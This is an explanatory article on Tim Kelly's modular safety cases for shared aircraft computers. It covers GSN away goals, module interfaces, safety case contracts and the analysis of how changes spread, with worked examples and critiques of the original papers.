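# Tim Kelly's modular safety cases: away goals, contracts and incremental certification

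## Before 2001: safety cases and the problem of shared aircraft computers

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. In Britain, new defence, nuclear and railway systems need one before a regulator will approve them. According to *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2021), the practice began in the nuclear industry in the 1950s, but its conceptual basis dates from the 1990s. A modular safety case consists of parts, each with its own argument and evidence and a declared interface to the rest, in the hope that a change to one part of the system will not require revisiting the whole argument. Tim Kelly, a computer scientist at the University of York, set out this idea in 2001. He was thinking particularly of aircraft computers on which many functions share the same processors.

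Kelly came to York as a research student in 1994, wrote his doctorate on safety arguments, and was the first to fully define the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language for such arguments. Sources disagree on the date of the thesis. The University of York's *The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)*, an account of the notation's influence, gives 1998 in the text and 1999 in the references. The Safety Critical Systems Club's *Library* lists the thesis as departmental report YCST 99/05, so he probably finished it in 1998 and the department issued it in 1999. He became a professor at York and left in 2019 for the Church of England. *Mentors*, an undated web page by a former colleague, describes him as priest in charge of the Four Towers Benefice and still active in research on assurance.

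### What a safety case contains

*Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction* (Kelly, 2001) divides a conventional safety case into four elements. The objectives are the safety requirements the system must meet. The evidence is the results of study, analysis and testing of the system. The argument explains how that evidence indicates that the system meets the requirements. The context is the basis on which the argument holds, such as how operators will use the system, how often and for how long, and what level of risk is tolerable.

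Engineers most easily leave out the argument, because test reports and calculations seem sufficient without it. Kelly (2011) told students in *Introduction to Safety Cases* that "Evidence without Argument is unexplained". *Safety Case Development*, a 1995 paper by Wilson, Kelly and McDermid, gives the example of a design with two redundant channels, or lanes. The argument is that two lanes are enough to meet the safety requirements so long as they fail independently. The evidence is reliability calculations for the hardware and an analysis confirming that no common fault disables both lanes. Without the argument, a reader can't tell that the analysis matters as much as the calculations.

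In the mid-1990s most safety cases were long linear documents in prose. When Wilson and colleagues studied examples from industry, they always had to annotate and cross-reference the text to extract the argument, though the argument they found was often convincing. They also noticed that much depended on a few key people who knew the design's unwritten assumptions. They did not think most safety cases were flawed, but they worried about cost and about the mistakes engineers might introduce when revising a document whose reasoning was hard to see.

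Researchers at York developed GSN to address this problem. They first tried to apply the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument directly, but industrial users wanted to present their reasoning at several levels of detail, so they combined Toulmin's ideas with methods that software engineers used to break down requirements. According to the University of York, early users such as Rolls-Royce got promising but inconsistent results. In response, Kelly's thesis defined the symbols clearly and set out a step-by-step method.

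A small argument from Yuan and Kelly shows the main symbols. The rectangle at the top is a goal, a claim that needs support, and it states that hazard H1 cannot occur. The parallelogram beneath it is a strategy, which explains how the author intends to break the claim down, here by appeal to diverse forms of evidence. Below the strategy are two more goals, which claim that formal analysis shows the condition behind H1 cannot occur and that extensive testing has never produced H1. Under each of these two goals, a circle called a solution refers to the evidence itself, the formal analysis for the first and the tests for the second. Solid-headed arrows run from each claim down to its support.

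Context appears at the side, in a box with rounded ends connected by a hollow-headed arrow. The H1 argument has none, but a larger example in Kelly's slides does. In that example, the claim that all identified hazards have been eliminated or sufficiently mitigated depends on two pieces of context, the list of hazards from an earlier analysis and the targets for tolerable risk. Adding a hazard to the list changes what the claim means, even though its wording stays the same.

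The diagram also makes it easier to see how much the top goal depends on each branch. Tests that never triggered H1 do not establish that H1 *cannot* occur, so an error in the formal analysis would leave the top goal with much weaker support than it appears to have from the two branches. A reader can trace that effect upwards from the circle, whereas in a long prose document they would have to know where to look.

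Before 2001, engineers mostly used GSN for arguments they could draw as a single structure, which suited systems whose design did not change.

### From separate boxes to shared processors

Commercial jets of the time had federated avionics, in which each major function had its own hardware unit. Nicholson, Conmy and colleagues explained in *Generating and Maintaining a Safety Argument for Integrated Modular Systems*, the year before Kelly's report, that the units might exchange data but certification treated each one essentially on its own. Much of the safety argument rested on physical separation. If navigation and engine control have no memory or processor in common, a fault in the navigation software cannot overwrite the engine controller's data or use up its processor time, and a short argument is enough to show this.

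But federated systems were hard to change. The software in each unit was tightly coupled to its hardware, so a small change in function or a discontinued chip could require extensive rework. A jet typically stays in service for 20 to 30 years, and over that time people forget the reasons for its design. Nicholson and colleagues reported that engineers upgrading a system often wrote a new safety case because revising the old one was too hard, and so lost earlier information or repeated work.

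Integrated modular avionics (IMA) runs several functions on shared processors, memory and data buses. Nicholson and colleagues used a model based on the industry standard ARINC 653, in which computing modules sit in cabinets around the aircraft and are connected by a network. Each application runs in one or more partitions, which the system keeps logically separate from other applications and the operating system. The partitions take turns on the processor in a fixed cycle, and each has its own protected memory. Its attractions are cheaper upgrades, interchangeable hardware and the ability to move a function from one processor to another, perhaps even while the system is running.

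Sharing also lets faults spread in ways that separate boxes prevented. Kelly's 2003 paper *Managing Complex Safety Cases* points out that a failure in one element may spread to others through shared memory or a shared bus. Federated designers got isolation from the physical layout with little extra effort. On a shared computer, somebody has to support the claim of isolation with evidence about the operating system, the scheduler and the memory protection, which are themselves shared. Nicholson and colleagues cite a 1996 list of certification problems by Bradley and others, which includes the danger that the units used to provide isolation will introduce common-cause failures.

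IMA is harder to argue about in some ways, but Nicholson and colleagues thought it could contain the effects of a change better than a federated system, because it actively enforces the segregation between applications and hides the hardware from them. This holds only if the partitioning works, and only for some changes. The researchers sorted changes into eight categories, from an alteration inside one partition to a new operating system, and expected that some would still require full re-certification. Existing standards gave little help. The civil ones still treated systems one at a time, and the British and American military ones did not cover IMA.

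### Three ways to certify a system that can change

If an IMA system can run the same functions in many arrangements, its developers must decide which arrangements the safety case covers. Kelly considered three options in 2001.

The first option is to list every possible configuration and justify each one. Kelly judged this infeasibly expensive for all but a small number of processing units and functions. A made-up example, not Kelly's, shows how quickly the number of configurations grows. Suppose each function runs on exactly one processor, which can be any of those available. With *f* functions and *p* processors, there are *p* choices for each function and so *p^f* configurations in all. Three functions on two processors give 2³ = 8, which a team could work through. Ten functions on four processors give 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576, and an eleventh function would multiply that by four.

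The example overstates the problem because real designs rule out many arrangements. A processor may not have enough memory, for instance, or two redundant copies of a function must run on different processors. If the four processors are identical, many of the million arrangements also differ only in how the processors are labelled. Counting those only once reduces the total for ten functions on four processors to 43,947, which would still take 120 years at one configuration a day. The example also leaves out different schedules on each processor and different versions of each function, which would increase the number.

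The second answer is to choose one configuration and write the safety case for that alone. This is feasible and close to what developers of fixed systems had always done. Kelly objected that it removes the flexibility that made IMA worth having, and that every later modification or addition to the architecture would need a completely new safety case.

Both objections are about cost. Kelly did not claim that a safety case for one fixed configuration would be less sound. It may well be the easiest of the three to get right, because the engineers know exactly which software will run together. A project that never expects to change its configuration would have little reason to go further. His reasoning applies to operators who expect changes over decades of service and do not want to pay to redo the whole argument each time.

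Nicholson and colleagues had proposed an intermediate approach: certifying a family of "logically equivalent" systems, whose members all have acceptably similar properties. If every application still meets its deadlines after a change, the timing part of the safety argument does not need rewriting, although the measurements supporting it are new. Someone must still collect evidence for each member of the family and show that a changed system belongs to it.

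Kelly chose the third answer, which was to build the safety case from parts that match the modular structure of the computer system, with interfaces that let engineers combine, remove and replace the parts. He wrote that three benefits "may be possible": a justified limit on how much of the safety case people must revise after a foreseen change, a baseline case that they can extend, and a set of variants for different configurations.

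Safety is harder to divide than hardware, because two functions that are each safe on their own can be unsafe together. Kelly wrote in 2003 that safety is not a "sum of parts" property. Some parts of an IMA safety case can match parts of the system, he wrote, but others have to cover the shared infrastructure and the interactions between elements, including unintended ones.

### Safety cases that were already divided

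In his 2003 paper, Kelly reviewed existing standards and showed that several already required, or at least assumed, more than one safety case for a single system, so the idea was less new than it sounds.

UK Defence Standard 00-55, on safety-related software, required a software safety case as part of the wider safety case that its companion standard, 00-56, required for the equipment. Claims in the software safety case had to link back to the requirements that the system safety case placed on the software. For extremely large or complex software, 00-55 allowed that the software safety case might need to be divided along the lines of the software's architecture. But its guidance warned that it is "impossible to present safety arguments about software in isolation", and it made the software case subordinate to the system case. The standard is therefore a precedent for dividing a safety case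 and recording the links between its parts, but a much weaker one for a part that stands on its own.

The European railway standard CENELEC 50129 comes closer to reuse. It distinguishes three types of safety case. A generic product safety case provides evidence that a product is safe in a variety of applications, a generic application safety case does so for one class of applications, and a specific application safety case covers a single installation. Kelly took an example from the British rail industry's handbook, the "Yellow Book". The safety case for a new signalling scheme can refer to a generic application case for using a points machine (the device that switches trains between tracks) at a particular type of junction, and that case can refer to the generic product case for the machine. CENELEC 50129 also reserves one of the six parts of a safety case for related safety cases. This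 part lists the other cases on which the safety case depends and explains how the safety conditions they impose have been met.

Kelly also saw that such divisions could wrongly suggest that the safety cases were independent. The Ministry of Defence's code for ship safety, JSP 430, called for separate safety cases for landing craft, boats, aircraft and anything else on a ship that could operate independently. Kelly thought these safety cases would rarely be independent, since the craft share an operating context and infrastructure with the ship, including the people available to run them.

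None of these standards dealt with shared processors whose contents might change several times in the life of an aircraft. According to the University of York, the defence companies QinetiQ and BAE Systems asked it in 2000 to extend GSN to handle safety cases built from modules. Kelly's 34-page report for QinetiQ is dated May 2001. He presented the later paper in February 2003 at the Safety-critical Systems Symposium, an annual meeting of engineers in the field. The paper's argument for a modular approach to IMA repeats the report's almost word for word. Kelly included the survey of standards to persuade practitioners that they were already partly using a modular approach.

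## The 2001 proposal: modules, away goals and contracts

A module in Kelly's 2001 report has the same four elements as a whole safety case (objectives, argument, evidence and context) but covers only one aspect of safety. He described two ways of dividing a case. In a vertical division, a claim in one module becomes the objective of another. For example, the claim in a system safety case that the software is safe becomes the objective of a software module. In a horizontal division, one module supports an assumption made in another. An argument that engineers have dealt with every identified hazard, for instance, depends on the assumption that they have identified all the hazards, which a separate module can support.

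Either way the modules depend on each other, and much of the proposal is about how to write those dependencies down.

### What a module has to declare

Kelly gave every module an interface with seven items:

1. The goals it supports, which are what the rest of the safety case can use.
2. The evidence it presents. Two safety analyses may contain conflicting models of the same equipment, and nobody can check for that without seeing both.
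3. The context it defines. Modules fit together only if their contexts are consistent.
4. Goals that need support from another module, as yet unknown. A software argument may depend on reliable sensors, for example, which is a matter for a hardware module.
5. Goals it relies on in a particular, named module. A software team might justify its choice of development standard by pointing to a hardware interlock, with the argument for the interlock in the hardware module.
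6. Evidence it relies on in a named module.
7. Context it relies on in a named module.

Items 4 and 5 differ in whether the author knows where the support will come from. In his 2003 paper, Kelly gave the dependencies as much importance as the modules. He warned that when teams divide up a safety case, each may assume the other is handling a safety objective, so neither does. An entry under item 4 makes such a gap visible, but only if somebody realised the need and wrote it down.

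Kelly chose to make each module a "grey box" rather than what software engineers call a black box, which would be simpler but would publish only the module's top claim. A module's author marks some goals as public and keeps the others private, but must expose all the evidence and context, including assumptions and justifications, however deep in the argument they appear. A private goal is only a step towards a public one, so the author can replace it without affecting other modules as long as the public goal still stands. Assumptions have to be exposed because even one three levels down limits where the public goal holds.

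Kelly used the European rocket Ariane 5 to illustrate the danger of hidden assumptions. It exploded on 4 June 1996, and investigators found a fault in the software of its inertial reference system. Bates, Bate and colleagues explain in *Safety case architectures to complement a contract-based approach to designing safe systems* that the software came from Ariane 4 and that the fault arose from a function that Ariane 5 no longer needed. The engineers were reusing software, not a safety case module, so the accident is evidence of the danger but not that Kelly's remedy works. If the assumption about the rocket had been declared, the engineers could at least have checked it.

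### The TopLevelArg example

Kelly illustrated the notation with an imaginary System X. The top goal of the module TopLevelArg is SysAccSafe, the claim that System X is acceptably safe. A small module icon in the corner of the goal marks it as public. The context is a list of the system's three safety-related functions. The strategy is to argue in turn that each function is safe, and Kelly treated the three differently to show what the notation can do.

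For function A, the goal FnASafe appears as an ordinary goal with a module reference below it. The reference is a box with a tab, like a folder, containing the name of another module, FnAArgument. It shows which module supports FnASafe but not which goal in that module provides the support.

For function B, the goal FnBSafe is an away goal, a reference to a goal stated and supported in another module. It looks like an ordinary goal with an extra strip along the bottom naming that module, here FnBArgument. TopLevelArg can't include any support beneath the away goal, because that support belongs in FnBArgument.

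For function C, the goal FnCSafe has only a diamond beneath it, the GSN symbol for a goal that nobody has developed yet.

Arguing function by function works only if the functions are independent. Kelly therefore attached another away goal, FunctionsInd, to the strategy. It claims that the functions are independent and refers to a module called IndependenceArg. He connected it with the hollow-headed arrow that GSN uses for context, whereas FnBSafe has the solid-headed arrow used for support. If FnBArgument is wrong, function B loses its support but the arguments for A and C are unaffected. If IndependenceArg is wrong, the arguments about all three functions might still be sound individually, but together they would no longer show that System X is safe. Bate and Kelly (2003), in *Architectural considerations in the certification of modular systems*, warned against confusing modular reasoning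 with modular behaviour, because putting two functions in separate modules of the argument does not separate them on the aircraft.

An away goal used as context can also replace a GSN justification, which is a short statement of why a step in the argument is reasonable. In Kelly's example, engineers argue that a component is reliable because of its service record in another application. This depends on the two applications being similar enough, which a one-sentence justification may not establish. An away goal can point to a full argument in another module that the applications are similar enough.

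Kelly also added away context and away solutions, which refer to context and evidence in other modules. An author can use them to cite another module's list of identified hazards or its operating records without copying the material.

The interface for TopLevelArg looks like this:

| Interface item | Entry for TopLevelArg |
|---|---|
| 1. Goals supported | SysAccSafe: System X is acceptably safe |
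| 2. Evidence presented | None |
| 3. Context defined | SRFunctions: the safety-related functions of System X |
| 4. Goals needing support | FnCSafe: function C is acceptably safe |
| 5. Goals relied on elsewhere | FunctionsInd in IndependenceArg; FnASafe in FnAArgument; FnBSafe in FnBArgument |
| 6. Evidence relied on elsewhere | None |
| 7. Context relied on elsewhere | None |

TopLevelArg has no evidence of its own, so all of its support has to come from other modules. The entry for FnASafe is slightly odd because Kelly listed it with the away goals, although his diagram shows an ordinary goal with a module reference. Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues later tried the method and objected that away goals "hard-wire" one module to another. In *Safety Case Composition Using Contracts*, they held that a goal with a module reference still needed a separate record of which goal in the named module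 supports it, which would put FnASafe under item 4 instead. The 2001 definitions seem to allow both readings.

Kelly also drew a summary diagram that shows only the modules. Solid arrows lead from TopLevelArg to FnAArgument and FnBArgument, and a hollow one leads to IndependenceArg. Each arrow means there is at least one link between the two modules. Function C has no module yet, so it doesn't appear, and someone looking only at this diagram could think the argument was complete. The missing support is visible only in the interface and the full argument.

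### Three steps for combining modules

To extend Kelly's example, suppose a team now writes the missing module and calls it FnCArgument. Kelly gave three steps for combining two modules.

1. **Match goals.** The engineers compare the goals that TopLevelArg needs (item 4) with those that FnCArgument supports (item 1), and then do the same in the other direction. FnCSafe should find its match here. A partial match is acceptable, since several modules may be needed to support one goal.
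2. **Check consistency.** If they find a match, they check that the evidence and context of the two modules (items 2 and 3) do not conflict.
3. **Resolve cross-references.** Wherever one module refers to a goal, a piece of evidence or a piece of context in the other (items 5 to 7), they check that it exists there.

The third step is weaker than it may sound because, as Fenn and colleagues point out, the goal that an away goal refers to may exist without support of its own. Elsewhere in the report, however, Kelly did require engineers to resolve every outstanding issue before treating a module's argument as fully supported.

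He compared this to rely-guarantee reasoning, a method that the computer scientist Cliff Jones proposed in 1983 for programs that run at the same time and may interfere with one another. A rely condition states what a program assumes about interference from the others, and a guarantee condition states what it will ensure if that assumption holds. In a safety case module, items 4 to 7 are the rely conditions and item 1 is the guarantee. The goals in item 1 hold if other modules provide everything in items 4 to 7 and nothing in them contradicts items 2 and 3. This is only an analogy, because the goals are written in English and an engineer has to judge whether two of them match.

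Kelly admitted that the second step is easy to state but hard to carry out. One module may contain a failure modes and effects analysis, which starts from the ways a component can fail and works out the consequences. Another may contain a fault tree, which starts from a hazard and works back to its possible causes. The same component failure can appear in both. If a frozen sensor always triggers an alarm in the first analysis but is undetectable in the second, at least one of them is wrong, but the documents look so different that a reader could easily miss the conflict. Conflicts can also arise between evidence and context. A calculation in one module may rest on an unstated assumption that two parts of the system are independent, while a design model in another shows a connection between them.

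Conflicts of context are sometimes easier to see. In Kelly's example, one module assumes an operating temperature of 10–20°C and another assumes 20–30°C. Each may be sound within its own range, but the combined argument needs both assumptions to be true. They are both true only at exactly 20°C, so the combined argument is useless for any real aircraft.

### Does the order matter?

Kelly wrote that engineers can combine three modules by joining two and then joining the result to the third, and that the order does not matter because composition is commutative. Bate and Kelly repeated this in 2003. Commutative means only that joining A to B gives the same result as joining B to A. With three modules, composition must also be associative, meaning that the grouping does not matter, and neither text includes an argument that it is.

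Modules whose contexts are compatible in pairs can still conflict when combined. For example, three applications may each need 40% of the time on one processor, and each may have a module that states this need as context. A team that checks the modules in pairs finds no conflict, because any two applications need only 80%, but all three together need 120%.

Kelly's procedure can catch this if the combined module keeps the context of both its parts. A and B together total 80%, so C fails the consistency check because only 20% is left. The same happens in any order, so in that sense he was right. However, each new module must be checked against everything already in the safety case, because checking pairs is not enough. The order also affects which application appears to be at fault, since the check always fails on the last one added.

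Kelly's report covers shared resources in its appendix, which contains a general avionics safety argument by C. H. Pygott. The argument requires evidence that the system can meet the needs of all its applications simultaneously, so an engineer who followed it would check the total demand directly.

### When modules support each other

Because the first step looks for matches in both directions, two modules can end up supporting each other. Kelly said this need not make the argument circular, since the references may concern separate branches. He is right, but a circular argument and a sound one can look the same from outside the modules. Bate and Kelly left the remark out of their version.

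An air-data module might have two public goals: that its altitude readings are correct and that its airspeed readings are correct. A navigation module might also have two: that its calculated position is correct and that its wind estimate is correct. The air-data module relies on the position goal, and the navigation module relies on the airspeed goal.

In the sound version, the altitude argument uses the aircraft's position to correct for local conditions, and flight tests provide the evidence for the position. The wind estimate uses the airspeed, and a calibration provides the evidence for the airspeed. Each module depends on the other, but both chains of support end in evidence.

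In the circular version, the only support for the airspeed readings is that they agree with the aircraft's change of position. The only support for the position is that the navigation software calculated it from correct airspeed readings. If the airspeed is wrong, the position will be wrong in the same way, and the two will still agree.

The interfaces list the same public goals and the same dependencies in both versions, because Kelly's format doesn't record which public goal depends on which outside goal. None of his three steps includes checking this. To rule out circularity, someone has to open the modules and follow each goal down until it reaches evidence.

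### Recording the match in a contract

When two or more modules fit together, Kelly wanted engineers to record the agreement in a safety case contract. He borrowed the idea from software engineering, where a contract lists what a component requires of others and what it provides to them. His contract is a table with four parts, filled in here for System X with the invented function C module:

| Part of the contract | What it records | Example entry |
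|---|---|---|
| Participants | The modules covered | TopLevelArg, FnBArgument, FnCArgument |
| Matched goals | The goal that needed support, the module that needed it, the module that supplies it, and the goal supplied | FnCSafe; TopLevelArg; FnCArgument; "Function C is acceptably safe in all flight modes" |
| Collective context and evidence | The items that the engineers agreed were consistent | The list of safety-related functions, the operating temperature range; test results for functions B and C |
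| Resolved cross-references | Each away goal, away context or away solution, with its source module and sink module | FnBSafe; TopLevelArg and FnBArgument |

The table shows that the engineers accepted a match but has no place to record their reasons. Fenn and colleagues replaced it because of this and other faults.

The contract is most useful when something changes. Suppose a new supplier rewrites function C and supports it with completely different evidence. The engineers check that the new module still provides the matched goal, that its context and evidence are consistent with what the contract lists, and that anything other modules refer to in it still exists. If so, they don't need to change TopLevelArg. They can also give the supplier the contract beforehand to specify what the new module has to achieve. The consistency check still has to cover everything, because a replacement that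 needs 40% of the processor where the old one needed 20% could satisfy every goal in the contract and still overload the computer.

In *Contract-Based Justification for COTS Component within Safety-Critical Applications*, Ye and Kelly (2004) adapted the contract for bought-in software, which suppliers may upgrade often and buyers usually can't inspect internally. Their example was a prototype system that advises engineers whether a military aircraft with faulty equipment is still fit to fly. It was to use a commercial database, and the hazard was that the system might understate the risk. Ye and Kelly analysed how the database could fail and wrote a goal ruling out each dangerous failure, such as failing to retrieve an entry. These goals formed one half of the contract, and they wrote them before choosing a product so that they could use them to compare the candidates.

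Ye and Kelly also recorded how strong the support for each goal had to be, on a scale with 4 as the highest level. Kelly's 2001 table has no column for this, so weak and strong support for a goal would look the same. In one of their examples, the application needs level 4 for the retrieval goal, but the evidence about the database reaches only level 2. The developers make up the difference by adding a check that detects and handles the failure, and they support that check to level 4. Ye and Kelly also changed the order of work, so that engineers would settle conflicts of context before matching any goals and reject the product if a conflict was too serious. Engineers could resolve smaller conflicts by adjusting an assumption, but this normally changed the claim and the strength of its support too.

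### Writing goals that other modules can meet

Replacing a module is practical only if more than one module could satisfy the contract. Kelly gave three rules for the context and goals at a module's boundary, all meant to keep the choice of modules wide.

Kelly advised authors not to restrict a module's context unnecessarily. He compared a module to a mains power adaptor. An adaptor qualified for 110–250 volts works in far more places than one qualified only for 110–120 volts. He accepted that some arguments need a narrow context. He didn't discuss the drawback of a wider one, which is that the evidence has to cover the whole declared range.

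Kelly thought that a goal still needing support should state a limit, "what you will accept", rather than an objective, "what you want". He took the distinction from the British principle that risks should be as low as reasonably practicable, in which a limit separates intolerable risk from tolerable risk and an objective separates tolerable risk from negligible risk. Suppose a system can tolerate one sensor failure in 100,000 hours, but its designers would like one in ten million hours. A sensor that fails once in a million hours is good enough, but it would not match a goal that stated only the rate the designers would like. Kelly thought the goal should ideally give both figures, so that whoever supplies the support knows what is essential and what would be better.

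The last rule is that a claim should state what is achieved, not how. For example, an application's module should rely on the claim that no other application can write to that application's memory, without mentioning the particular chip or operating system that prevents it. If the aircraft's owner later changes the hardware, a new module can support the same claim and the application's argument doesn't need rewriting. The module that supports the claim still has to list its evidence and context in its own interface, so the mechanism remains visible.

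## 2001 to 2003: arranging modules so that changes stay local

A contract between modules saves work only if a change stays on one side of it, which depends on where the module boundaries are. Kelly used the term "safety case architecture" for the way a safety case is divided into modules and the dependencies between them. In 2003 he added the modules' externally visible properties to the definition, following a textbook on software architecture. Kelly wrote that a person can build a tree house one piece at a time but needs an overall design before building a skyscraper.

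### Where to put the boundaries

Kelly took four principles from software design:

- **High cohesion and low coupling.** Each module should cover one closely related set of objectives and refer to other modules as little as possible.
- **Boundaries that follow responsibilities.** Modules should match the division of work between teams and companies.
- **Room for expansion.** The architecture should have clear points where engineers can attach arguments for functions they add later.
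- **Isolation of change.** Arguments that will probably change, such as those about an application, should be separate from stable ones, such as those about the operating system.

These criteria for drawing module boundaries can conflict. If two companies each build half of a braking function, a boundary that follows their contract separates objectives that should stay together for cohesion. Kelly did not rank the criteria.

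Kelly also borrowed the idea of an abstraction layer from software design. For example, a system safety case may require software that meets a safety integrity level (SIL) from Defence Standard 00-55, while the supplier has evidence for a development assurance level (DAL) from DO-178B, the civil aviation software standard. Both are grades of rigour, but their detailed requirements differ. Kelly put a module between the system's safety argument and the supplier's. In it, the SIL claim is broken into specific requirements, such as those for testing and coding standards, and the work required for the DAL is listed and used to support them. A later project might reuse this module, though Kelly warned that the links between the two sets of requirements would be more complex than in his diagram.

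### Testing an architecture against imagined changes

Kelly thought it was hard to know in advance whether an architecture would be easy to maintain, so he adapted the Software Architecture Analysis Method (SAAM), which Kazman and colleagues had developed for software. In SAAM, evaluators write scenarios and separate those the software should handle as it stands from those that would require changing it. They walk through each scenario and estimate the effort of any changes. If unrelated scenarios require changes to the same component, that component may have too many functions.

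In Kelly's version, engineers list every credible change over the system's life and work out which modules each would affect. A local change affects one module, a non-local change affects several, and an architectural change affects a large proportion of them. Ideally, every credible change would be local.

His example has two applications, A and B, on a shared computer. AppAArg and AppBArg are the safety arguments for the two applications, and InteractionArg is the argument that the interactions between them are safe. All three support SysArg, the argument for the whole system. AppAArg and AppBArg also rely on InteractionArg as context, because the argument for each application depends on the assumption that the other will not interact with it unsafely.

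Suppose a team rewrites application A but keeps to its contracts with the other modules. Only AppAArg needs revision, so the change is local.

If the new version of A interacts with B differently, the team must also re-examine InteractionArg. AppBArg can stay as it is if InteractionArg still supports the same claims about B's safety. This change is non-local and affects two of the four modules.

Finally, suppose engineers change how the computer manages memory, which creates new ways for applications to interfere with each other by accident. InteractionArg needs revision, and its claims may change enough to affect both AppAArg and AppBArg. Even SysArg may need a different claim about interactions. Kelly classed this as an architectural change and thought its wide effects unsurprising, since it alters a service that everything depends on.

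In the local case, Kelly simply stipulated that the rewritten application meets its contracts, which engineers on a real project would have to check.

In a later York paper, *High Level Organization of Safety Arguments*, Bates, Bate and McDermid give a small example of a scenario changing a design. They began with one module for software and one for hardware. This was easy to understand, but they expected so many cross-links between the two that the architecture would not survive larger changes. They therefore moved the arguments that concern both, such as those about the compiler and run-time behaviour, into a third module. They predicted that new hardware would strongly affect the hardware module, weakly affect the shared one and not affect the software module, provided the new hardware introduced no new system hazards to which the software contributed.

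### A generic architecture for shared aircraft computers

Kelly applied these ideas to Pygott's general avionics safety argument, reorganising it into the modules below. The right-hand column shows which arguments he hoped engineers could make once, whatever applications were on the computer, and which they would have to make for each configuration.

| Module | What it argues | Kelly's category |
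|---|---|---|
| TopLevelArg | The platform is safe in any of its possible configurations | Once for all |
| ConfigurationRulesArg | The rules for combining applications are safe | Once for all |
| HardwareArg | The hardware executes the software correctly | Once for all |
| CompilationArg | The compiler translates the software correctly | Once for all |
| ResourcingArg | Applications have enough time, memory and communications | Once for all |
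| PlatFaultMgtArg | The platform detects and manages faults | Once for all |
| ModeChangeArg | The platform can safely move applications between processors | Once for all |
| TransientArg | The platform is safe during start-up and shut-down | Once for all |
| InteractionIntArg | The mechanisms for intended interactions are sound | Once for all |
| NonInterfArg | Applications do not interfere with each other by accident | Once for all |
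| ApplnAArg (one per application) | Application A is safe | Listed under both |
| ApplnInteractionArg | The interactions between applications are safe | Depends on configuration |
| SpecificConfigArg | This particular configuration is safe | Depends on configuration |

The double listing of ApplnAArg is probably a slip, since Kelly's text treats it as dependent on the configuration.

Some of these modules cover dangers that an argument about one application could easily miss. TransientArg, for example, covers a problem that Pygott pointed out. A process that starts quickly might report a slower one as failed just because the slower one has not yet begun to communicate. The platform could then use up much of its spare capacity before any real fault had occurred.

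Kelly separated intended from unintended interactions, a distinction he took from the railway standard CENELEC 50129. Application A sending B an airspeed reading is an intended interaction, while A overwriting B's memory is an unintended one, caused by a person's error or a failure. A failed processor that floods a shared data bus with messages falls between the two, because it disrupts another processor through a connection that is supposed to exist.

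The distinction determines which arguments engineers can reuse. NonInterfArg can be based on general properties of the platform, such as a memory management unit that keeps applications out of each other's memory whatever those applications do. Intended interactions depend on which applications are present, so no single argument can cover them all. For example, A might send B the wrong airspeed, or the bus might corrupt the right one. ApplnInteractionArg must cover both possibilities, but part of its support is reusable, because InteractionIntArg supports the claim that the bus carries data correctly.

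Kelly then estimated the effects of three changes:

| Change | Modules to write or update | Modules untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Modify application A | ApplnAArg | 13 others |
| Add application C | Write ApplnCArg; update SpecificConfigArg and ApplnInteractionArg | 12 others |
| Introduce a new type of hardware | HardwareArg and others that deal with the hardware, such as InteractionIntArg | No number given |

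The totals refer to his diagram, which Bate and Kelly also used in 2002. It shows 14 modules, including one for application B and one for the platform in general, but omits ModeChangeArg. Kelly expected the effects of new hardware to spread further than those of the other two changes, possibly to the compilation argument.

These estimates were made on paper, and nobody had changed a real system and counted the affected modules. They all assume that the updated modules keep the same interfaces. Kelly also listed removing an application, adding or removing processors and changing the data bus as credible changes, but left them out of the table.

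A count of modules is also a poor measure of the amount of work. ApplnInteractionArg is one module however many applications there are, but adding an eleventh application creates up to ten new pairs to consider. Another reason the estimate for adding an application looks optimistic is that Kelly's 12 untouched modules include ResourcingArg, even though a new application adds to the total demand for processor time and memory. ResourcingArg could stay the same if it covered a fixed budget and SpecificConfigArg included a check that the new total was within it, but Kelly did not spell out such an arrangement.

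### Dividing by subsystem, function or hazard

In his 2003 paper, Kelly compared several ways of dividing a safety case. The simplest is by subsystem, an approach he found in the guidance to Defence Standard 00-55. It suits systems whose parts need different levels of integrity, and it usually matches how companies divide the work. But a safety function such as stopping an aircraft may involve several subsystems, so a reader has to assemble the argument for it from several parts of the safety case.

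Dividing the safety case by safety function puts most of the argument about each function in one place, but the functions may interact. Engineers can discuss the interactions within each function's safety case, which is easier to follow, or in a separate one, which is easier to maintain. Dividing by hazard also makes the safety reasoning easier to understand, but hazards cut across both systems and functions. Kelly thought a company would in effect need a project team for each hazard, and somebody would still have to consider how the hazards interact.

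Dividing the safety case by subsystem is not enough for IMA, because there are too many combinations to argue about one by one. Kelly suggested two additions, which a project could use together. One is a set of configuration blueprints that define permitted combinations, preferably whole classes of them. A module contains the argument that the blueprints are safe, and operators may then use any configuration within them. This resembles the family of equivalent systems proposed by Nicholson and colleagues, and ConfigurationRulesArg had a similar role in 2001. As Pygott had noted, someone must also show that the equipment in the aircraft belongs to the approved set.

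The other addition is a "backplane" argument, named after the board that a computer's other circuit boards plug into. It establishes that the platform keeps memory separate and that any interference over the data buses is predictable and manageable. The argument for each application can then rely on these claims and include much less about the other applications.

Kelly also listed four dangers of dividing a safety case. Engineers may fail to consider interactions between the parts. They may spend too much effort on one part and too little on another, and a weak part can undermine stronger ones that depend on it. Two teams may do the same work, which wastes money but does not make the system less safe, or they may leave an objective that neither team addresses. Kelly blamed all four on a poor understanding of the overall structure and hoped that planning the architecture early would reduce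 "some of these problems".

### Designing the system and its safety case together

A well-organised safety case architecture is little help if the computer's design does not support it. Bate and Kelly therefore proposed in their 2003 journal article that engineers consider the two together. For each interaction between components, the engineers write a GSN argument that the design will meet its objectives. Wherever the argument could take more than one form, they have a design choice. They turn the lowest goals into questions about the design and mark each question "essential" if the system must have the property concerned, or "value added" if the system would only benefit from it.

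Their example is a control loop in which software reads a sensor, calculates a response and moves an actuator, while a health monitor checks that the loop is behaving correctly. The monitor could detect faults in the calculation software by relying on that software's own health reports, which keeps the monitor simple but means trusting a component that may be failing. Or it could check the inputs and outputs itself, which protects it better from other components' failures but makes it more complex and more likely to need changing when the calculation software changes.

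Another design choice was static scheduling, in which each task always runs in its own fixed time slot. This met the essential requirement for predictable behaviour but did badly on two value-added questions, because the system could not grow easily or degrade gracefully if a task overran. Bate and Kelly recommended fixed-priority scheduling, in which more urgent tasks run first, but noted that other objectives might rule it out.

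Bate and Kelly classed every question about ease of change as value added, because a system that is expensive to change can still be safe. Their example does more to illustrate the method than to test it, because the answer to six of the ten timing questions was that more information about the design was needed. They also added a module called TimingArg to the generic architecture, to support ResourcingArg.

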